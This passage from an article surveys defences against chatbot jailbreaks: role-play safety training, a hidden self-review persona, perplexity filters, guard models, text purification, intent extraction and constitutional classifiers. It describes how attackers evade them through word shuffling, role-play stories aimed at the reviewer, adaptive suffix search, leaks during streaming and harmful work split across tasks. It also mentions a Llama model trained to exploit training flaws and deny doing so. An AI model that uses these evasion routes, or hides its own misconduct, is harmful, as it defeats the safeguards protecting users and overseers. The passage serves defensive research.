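Liao and colleagues tested the defence on two models, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2, using ten roles. They list a well-known character prompt, AIM, among their attacks, but the main results cover only a cipher and an attack that hides requests in computer code. With the defence, GPT-5.2's refusals rose from 63.5% to 68.0% for the cipher and from 95.6% to 100% for the code attack. Kimi K2's rose from 85.5% to 95.8% for the cipher and from 39.5% to 60.9% for the code attack. These results show some general benefit but are not evidence about role-play attacks.

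The contest between attacker and defender is more relevant. Liao and colleagues saved copies of both at four points during 1,000 rounds and tested each saved attacker against each saved defender on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

| Attacker after | No defence | Defender after 250 rounds | After 500 | After 750 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 rounds | 71 | 74 | 76 | 79 | 84 |
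| 500 rounds | 68 | 70 | 73 | 77 | 80 |
| 750 rounds | 66 | 70 | 74 | 76 | 79 |
| 1,000 rounds | 62 | 65 | 69 | 72 | 76 |

Against the attacker with the most training, the defence raised refusals from 62% to 76%. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% range of about 1 to 27 percentage points for the increase, so the defence probably helps, but how much is very uncertain. When attacker and defender had trained for the same number of rounds, the refusal rate stayed between 73% and 76%, so the defender kept pace with the attacker but did not get ahead. The defender from round 250 refused 74% of requests from the attacker of that round and 65% from the final attacker, so a defender that stopped training would have fallen behind.

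All of these results are refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues showed that an answer can be harmless without being a refusal, so the final defender may have given harmful answers to far fewer than the 24% of requests it did not refuse. A response counted as a refusal can also be harmful, since a character can mock a request and then fulfil it. A score for harmful content would have been more useful.

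The defence did not make the models worse at playing roles, as measured by RoleBench. GPT-5.2's score rose from 23.4 to 35.6, and Kimi K2's from 24.6 to 35.4. Most of Kimi K2's gain came from the examples, since it scored only 26.5 without them. The examples teach the model how a character speaks, so the gain may have little to do with safety. RoleBench also doesn't focus on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a safety rule would be most likely to worsen the model's answers.

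Liao and colleagues report better results for their method than for SaRFT, but they tested SaRFT on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and their own method on GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. The comparison is unfair to SaRFT because it doesn't separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the model.

### A separate persona that reviews the answer

A role-play defence can also add a persona. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a model to review its own answers under a second persona that plays no part in writing them. They store this persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model answers the user. The system then switches the adapter on and adds an instruction to review the answer, and the model writes an assessment that ends in "pass" or "fail". The user never sees the review, and the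 system removes it before the conversation continues.

With this arrangement, the reviewer can't make the model's answers worse. A developer can make the reviewer as sensitive as necessary, as long as it only reports problems. But if a service blocks every answer that fails the review, false alarms affect users as they would with any other filter.

To train the reviewer, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged bad behaviour. The model being trained answered under one set. Claude then reviewed the answer with access to both sets, which gave it information that the answer alone lacked. The 28,321 examples covered 11 subjects, including jailbreak attempts.

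The main experiment used a version of Llama 3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented flaws in its training and to deny doing so. It did not involve role-play. The reviewer detected 96.6% of the affected answers and correctly passed 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama 3.3-70B that read the same answers detected 46.1% of the affected ones. The reviewer evidently had access to information inside the model that was not in the answers.

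Dietz and colleagues ran a smaller test of jailbreaks on Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3-27B. They used DAN and a newer technique, Policy Puppetry, and made attempts both by hand and with Petri, an automated testing tool. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave harmful content and the reviewer still passed it. None of the 30 attempts aimed only at the main model succeeded.

Zero in 30 attempts is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The paper doesn't report how many of the attempts got anything harmful from the main model. If it refused in some of them, the reviewer had nothing to catch. Still, the result suggests that a character prompt that works on the main model doesn't automatically work on the reviewer, even though the two share most of their weights and the reviewer can read the prompt.

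When Petri targeted the reviewer directly, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Most of the successful attacks used role-play, with a story about hypnosis. Adding a short remark about jailbreaks to the review instruction stopped Petri for 50 attempts on Qwen but made no difference on Gemma. The reviewer is therefore most useful against attackers who don't know it exists. A separate classifier that screens the answer without reading the attacker's prompt would not be exposed to the story in the same way.

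### Fiction that should not meet a refusal

A crime writer might ask for a scene in which an innkeeper who has poisoned a guest taunts a detective over tea. The scene needs a cold voice and some hint of a motive, but it doesn't need to name the poison. Someone who wanted a working method of poisoning could ask for the same character and setting in mostly the same words, but insist that the innkeeper explain exactly what she did.

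A detector that relies on framing would have trouble telling the two requests apart, and one that looks for harm might flag both, since each describes a poisoning. Activation capping might remove the dangerous details, but it could also make the innkeeper talk like a consultant. An innkeeper who stays in character and keeps her secret would suit the writer and give the other person nothing useful. To write her that way, the model has to recognise which details would help someone outside the story, and the D'Artagnan and Freddy Krueger examples don't show how reliably it can.

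*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes the problem as a trade-off between the richness of a character and the safety of what it says, using a game involving the Joker as its example. It proposes a training method that balances several preferences, and reports that this improves safety without making the role-play worse. The right balance presumably differs between characters, since a small loss of menace could ruin the Joker but hardly matters for Marta.

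Counting refusals would miss much of this damage. If the innkeeper breaks off to condemn poisoning and recommends that the detective seek professional support, the writer can't use the scene, but it isn't counted as an over-refusal because the model answered the request. To detect this, researchers would have to give the model harmless scenes with dark characters, with and without the defence, and ask readers who don't know which version is which whether the characters are still convincing.

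## Filters that restore shuffled text or screen the answer

A filter works outside the model, so a developer can add one without editing the model's hidden states. It can check the request as the user typed it, the request with its meaning restored, or the model's answer. For the shuffled request for a lemon cake, these are three different texts.

| Where the filter works | What it reads |
|---|---|
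| Input as it stands | cake a lemon me for recipe give |
| Input after restoration | Give me a recipe for lemon cake. |
| Answer | Heat the oven. Mix the flour, sugar, butter and eggs, then add the grated lemon peel … |

The second row assumes that the restoration succeeds. The methods researchers have tested for restoring altered prompts were designed for other alterations and would probably leave this sentence shuffled.

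### Screening the request as it stands

One simple filter measures how improbable a text is. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the filter combines these into a score called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, and if every token has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is 1,000. The filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. "Cake a lemon me for recipe give" would score much higher than the same words in order, so a strict threshold would catch most heavy shuffling. But it would also block this harmless request, because perplexity measures only how unusual the text is. A fluent role-play prompt would normally pass.

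Even ordinary text can cause false alarms. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter against four attacks, none of which shuffled words, and found that it reduced the average success rate from 35% to 21%. With the filter in place, GPT-4 also rejected 8.3% of harmless exam questions on average, and 18.6% of the school mathematics problems.

A guard model should do better because it is trained to recognise harmful requests. In Reza and colleagues' test, WildGuard caught 71% of the shuffled requests but hardly any with reversed letters, the alteration used in an attack called FlipAttack. This is probably because shuffling leaves the words whole, while reversal breaks them into unfamiliar tokens. WildGuard also flagged requests much less often when some letters were missing than when the words were shuffled, although models could restore the missing letters well.

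A detection rate of 71% still gives an attacker a good chance of getting a request through, because they can shuffle it in many ways and try each version. If WildGuard had an independent 71% chance of catching each version, at least one of five would get past it 82% of the time (1 − 0.71⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because the versions contain the same words and a request that is easy to recognise in one order is likely to be easy to recognise in another.

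An attack that gets past the filter must still work on the chatbot, and the versions that WildGuard misses may be the ones that the chatbot can't interpret either. Reza and colleagues did not test their attacks on models protected by input filters, so their results don't show how many harmful answers WildGuard would have prevented.

### Safety training on shuffled requests

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse more reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested one such model, VLGuard, as one of four open models in their shuffling experiment. VLGuard is a multimodal chatbot, not a separate guard model as its name suggests, and it has extra training on examples of safe responses to images and text. The table compares it with two of the other models. Each pair gives the success rate of the benchmark's own attack, then the rate when words and images are shuffled and the attacker gets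 up to ten tries.

| Benchmark | VLGuard | LLaVA-NEXT | InternVL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 9.5% → 40.8% | 44.0% → 62.7% | 40.3% → 71.0% |
| HADES | 4.4% → 27.6% | 47.2% → 82.8% | 8.8% → 79.9% |
| SafeBench | 29.4% → 66.6% | 44.4% → 74.0% | 38.6% → 82.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that shuffling easily breaks this kind of safety training. Shuffling made VLGuard much less safe, but VLGuard still had the lowest attack success rate of the four models on every benchmark, with and without shuffling. Its extra training evidently carried over to some shuffled requests, although the models also differ in other ways.

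The extra tries also make shuffling look more damaging. Ten independent tries of the unshuffled attack could have succeeded on up to 63% of requests in MM-SafetyBench, 36% in HADES and 97% in SafeBench. The success rates with shuffling are all below these limits, so repetition alone could explain them. On MM-SafetyBench's economic harm questions, success rose from 3.3% to 50.8%, well above the limit of 28%. However, the 3.3% comes from only four successes, so that limit is uncertain.

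VLGuard and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both held up best on HADES, perhaps because the violent or abusive words in the HADES texts remain recognisable in any order. This fits the WildGuard result and suggests that guard models and safety training both work better against shuffling when the request names the harm directly.

Zhao and colleagues also take their success against commercial models as evidence that shuffling bypasses the companies' external filters. They could not observe those filters, so it is unclear which filters were running and whether they checked the text, the image or both.

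### Attackers who know about the filter

Filters often look stronger in tests than they would against someone who had studied them. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on Llama 3-8B with attacks that search for a string of tokens to add to a request. When the search ignored the filter, the attack succeeded on 8.0% of requests. When the search targeted both the filter and the model, with the same limit on computing, the attack succeeded on 88.0%, and a longer search raised this to 99.3%.

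These attackers had full access to the model and the filter, which users of a commercial service do not have. Chen and colleagues also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so the figures may overstate the harm. The contrast between 8% and 88% is still informative because both tests used the same judge. Someone who shuffles words by hand could adapt in a similar way, by moving fewer words until the perplexity falls below the threshold.

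### Removing an attack by damaging the text

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence called text purification. It first replaces random tokens in the prompt with blanks or other random tokens. In the main tests, each token had a 25% chance of replacement. A second model then restores the text, and the result goes to the chatbot or to a safety detector. An added string of gibberish rarely survives, because the second model is unlikely to predict the replaced tokens from their context. An ordinary request is easier to restore this way.

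The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces the idea to a defence for text classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. The defence blanked out words in news articles and reviews and filled the gaps again. This made classifiers more accurate when attackers had replaced words or changed letters.

An ideal purifier would choose the original text x₀ from the damaged text z according to

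p(x₀ | z) ∝ p(x₀) × p(z | x₀).

The first factor on the right is how likely the text was before the random damage, and the second is how likely the damage was to turn it into z. The first factor is tiny for gibberish, so the purifier tends to replace gibberish with more ordinary text.

The second factor is a problem for shuffled text because purification assumes that damage replaces words without moving them. In the shuffled request for a cake, six of the seven words are in the wrong place ("for" is still fifth), so the purifier would have to treat all six as random replacements. If each word is one token and the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, as in Chen's experiments, random replacement is extremely unlikely to produce those exact six words. An ideal purifier would almost certainly leave the words where they are, because it would restore the normal order only if the normal sentence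 were about 10³¹ times as likely as the shuffled one to begin with.

The version with blanks can't reorder the words. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill the blanks, they told it to leave all the other words unchanged. There is a 13% chance that none of the seven words in the cake request is replaced with a blank, and GPT-4o would then return the sentence still shuffled. If "lemon" were replaced, the remaining words wouldn't identify the flavour, and the user might get a recipe for chocolate cake.

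### What purification achieved

Chen and colleagues tested purification against six attacks, using 50 AdvBench requests. Four of the attacks add a string found by computer search, one searches for a readable prompt, and one puts examples of answered requests before the real one. None shuffles words. Under the first five attacks, Vicuna-7B refused at most 4% of the requests without a defence and 86% to 98% with purification.

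Purification had the opposite effect on the attack with examples, where it reduced refusals. Vicuna refused 66% of these requests without a defence, but 30% when purification used blanks and 16% when it used random words. Llama 3-8B's refusals also fell, from 86% to about 70%. Purifying a long prompt may have removed signs of harm that the model would otherwise have detected.

Some of this fall may be less serious than it looks. Purification sometimes makes a request harmless, for example by turning a request to break into a network into one about logging in. The phrase-matching judge still counts an answer to the harmless version as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues did not check the content of the answers, so their results don't show how often this happened.

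They also calculated a guarantee for a safety detector that examines many damaged copies of the same prompt. Suppose that each token has a chance β of becoming a blank, and that the detector finds a share p of the copies harmful after restoration. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the new share is at least

p − (1 − β^d).

The formula works because all the attacker's tokens become blanks with probability β^d. When they do, the copy is identical to one made from the original prompt, so the detector gives the same result. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.995, replacing two tokens leaves a share of at least 0.995 − 0.99 = 0.005. Replacing three gives a negative bound, so there is no guarantee.

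In the experiments, the system classed a prompt as harmful if more than about 46 copies in a million looked harmful. Such a low threshold makes false alarms a concern. Chen and colleagues chose it using a set of harmless prompts but did not measure false alarms on a separate set. With GPT-4o as the detector, the guarantee covered two replaced tokens on average. When they recalculated the average guarantee with a threshold of 10%, it fell to zero.

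Swapping two words counts as two replacements, so a guarantee of this size could cover a single swap. It would not cover the shuffled cake request, which differs from the original in six places. The guarantee also applies only to the detector's verdict, not to the chatbot's answer. Checking one prompt required a million copies, and all the calculations took about two weeks on eight powerful graphics processors. The version that produced the refusal rates above needs much less computation.

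Smaller chatbots struggle to restore text. Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 often repeated their instructions or produced irrelevant text instead. GPT-4o could fill in blanks, but when random words had replaced the originals, it changed too many words and often replaced harmful words with harmless ones. A detector that reads the restored text would then miss the harmful request.

### Extracting the request from its wrapping

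Li and colleagues' own defence, SecurityLingua, shortens a prompt to the words that express what the user wants. A small model estimates the probability that each word is worth keeping, and the system keeps those above 50%. From the role-play about Marta, it might keep only "tell how she makes her lemon cake". SecurityLingua adds this short version to the system message as the user's intention and sends it to the chatbot with the original prompt. The chatbot then decides whether to refuse.

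To train the small model, the team collected about 221,000 pairs of long and short prompts, a little over half of them harmless. They first used GPT-4o to write the missing prompt in each pair, but it rejected 73.7% of the harmful prompts, so they used less restrictive models for most of those. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble when they first used a language model to restore damaged text, because it refused to reproduce some passages as inappropriate. A restoring filter built from a safety-trained chatbot may have the same problem.

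The table compares SecurityLingua with other defences in Li's tests. The success rates are averages over four attacks on Llama 2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, calculated from the individual results. The refusal rates are for GPT-4 on four sets of harmless exam questions.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| Model analyses the user's intention first | 9.9% | 0% |
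| SmoothLLM | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| Trained input classifier | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Erase-and-check (tests many altered copies) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| SecurityLingua | 1.3% | 0% |

SecurityLingua also added little overhead, an average of 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt. SmoothLLM added about 4,260 tokens and Erase-and-check about 9,000, because both process many copies of the prompt.

The paper illustrates its method with role-play prompts, but its tests provide little evidence about them. One of the four attacks used hand-written prompts from a website called Jailbreak Chat, and it never succeeded on any of the three models even without a defence, so SecurityLingua had nothing to improve. SecurityLingua helped most against an attack that combines a prompt with a string found by random search, cutting that attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 93% to 5%. It also did well against an attack in which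 a second model keeps rewriting the request, and some of those rewrites may have used role-play.

Exam questions are also an easy test for over-refusal, since they contain no fiction and little that sounds dangerous. A request for a scene in a crime novel would be a harder test. If SecurityLingua kept the words about a poisoning and dropped those about the novel, the chatbot would receive a misleading summary alongside the full prompt. It might still recognise the fiction from the full prompt, but the tests don't show how often it would.

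Li and colleagues did not test shuffled words either. SecurityLingua could not reorder them, because it can only keep or drop words. From the shuffled cake request, it might extract "cake lemon recipe give", which shows the topic clearly but is no easier to read than the original.

### A filter that could handle shuffling

A filter designed for shuffled text would have a language model restate the request as a normal sentence, then pass the restatement to a guard model. In Reza and colleagues' tests, models earned only about half of the possible points for restoring shuffled requests, though the lemon cake request should be easy to restore. A poor restoration may lose the detail that makes a request harmful, so a guard model could do worse with the restored text than with the shuffled original. Screening both versions and blocking the request if either looks harmful would avoid this problem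 but cause more false alarms.

The restoring model also needs to interpret altered text at least as well as the chatbot it protects. Otherwise, an attacker can look for an alteration that the chatbot can interpret but the filter can't. This puts small filters at a disadvantage, but the developer could use a more capable model to restore only the prompts with unusually high perplexity. The hurried writer who asked for a lemon cake recipe would then get it after a slight delay instead of being refused.

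### Screening the answer

A filter on the answer doesn't have to undo the shuffling, because the chatbot has already decoded the request. The filter only has to recognise a recipe. A useful recipe must give the ingredients and steps, and the chatbot will normally write these in plain language whether the request was in order, shuffled or addressed to a role-play character. A new way of disguising requests therefore helps an attacker little if the answers look the same as before.

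An answer filter can also let through harmless replies to harmful requests. For example, a chatbot may misread a shuffled harmful request and only describe the accompanying picture. An input filter has to decide whether to block the request before the chatbot replies.

Anthropic has developed filters called constitutional classifiers, named after a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers their use against universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests with little adaptation, and draws on thousands of hours of red teaming. These jailbreaks are especially dangerous because someone who finds one can ask a series of questions.

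The paper instructs a judge model to compare each answer with a list of topics that a full answer should cover. To count as getting past the defence, an answer must cover at least a set number of them. The judge also checks technical depth, whether key terms appear in the right context, and whether the answer offers concrete steps. An incomplete answer can still count if it makes significant progress.

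This standard is closer to StrongREJECT's than to HarmBench's because it requires useful information in the answer. But a list of topics is worse for catching errors. A cake recipe that covered the flour, lemon peel and oven but gave ten times too much salt might satisfy the list, unless the judge noticed the mistake.

### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes this system's successor, which includes probes, exchange classifiers and two-stage classifiers. Probes read the model's hidden states, as in Bosco and Srinivasan's steering defence. An exchange classifier evaluates a request and its answer together.

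Reading the request together with the answer matters when the answer looks harmless by itself. Suppose a user tells the chatbot to write "brick" for "lemon" and "wall" for "cake". The answer would be a strange recipe for a brick wall, and a filter that read only the answer might not connect it with baking. A filter that also read the request would see what the words stood for, but any role-play or shuffling in the request might mislead it. Dietz and colleagues' reviewer had this weakness, since most of the successful attacks on it used a story.

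Two-stage screening can reduce the compute needed for such checks to a practical level. The first classifier uses little compute and reads every exchange. The second uses more and reads only the exchanges that the first flags. In an invented example, the first classifier uses 1% as much compute as producing the answer, the second uses 50%, and the first flags 2% of exchanges. Screening then takes 1% + 2% × 50% = 2% of the compute used to produce the answers, instead of the 50% needed if the second classifier read everything.

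The second stage also reduces false alarms. If the first stage flags 2% of harmless exchanges and the second also flags 5% of those, the system blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges. But the second stage never receives the harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, the system catches about 90%.

Fixed sets of old prompts are a poor test of such a system because they can't adapt to it. Cunningham and colleagues instead used human attackers, with support from HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws. The British and American government AI institutes (UK AISI and US CAISI) and FAR.AI, a research organisation, also attacked various versions. Failed attacks by these people are better evidence of the system's security than failed fixed prompts, but they can't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. Anthropic's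 staff also monitor the classifiers on real traffic, which includes the novelists and hurried writers missing from most tests of over-refusal.

### When the answer is not in plain language

An answer filter loses its main advantage if the answer is disguised too. A user could ask for the cake recipe with its words shuffled, and the filter would face the same problem as a filter on shuffled requests. A long shuffled recipe is harder to follow than a short shuffled request, so the user might get little out of it. Other disguises are easier to reverse, such as Base64, which any computer can decode. A developer could decode common formats before screening or block answers in formats that the filter can't read, though programmers sometimes have good reasons to use such formats.

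Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it. A filter that waits for the full text delays every answer, while one that checks the text as it appears may let the first part through before it recognises the harm. Recipes normally list the ingredients first, so a user may already have something useful when the filter stops the rest.

A filter that judges one exchange at a time can miss harmful work that is spread across several answers. Such a filter could have approved each of the small technical tasks in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

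Whether an answer is harmful may also depend on who asked for it, which a filter can't determine from the answer. For example, both defenders and attackers can use a proof of concept like those in Saebo and colleagues' tests.
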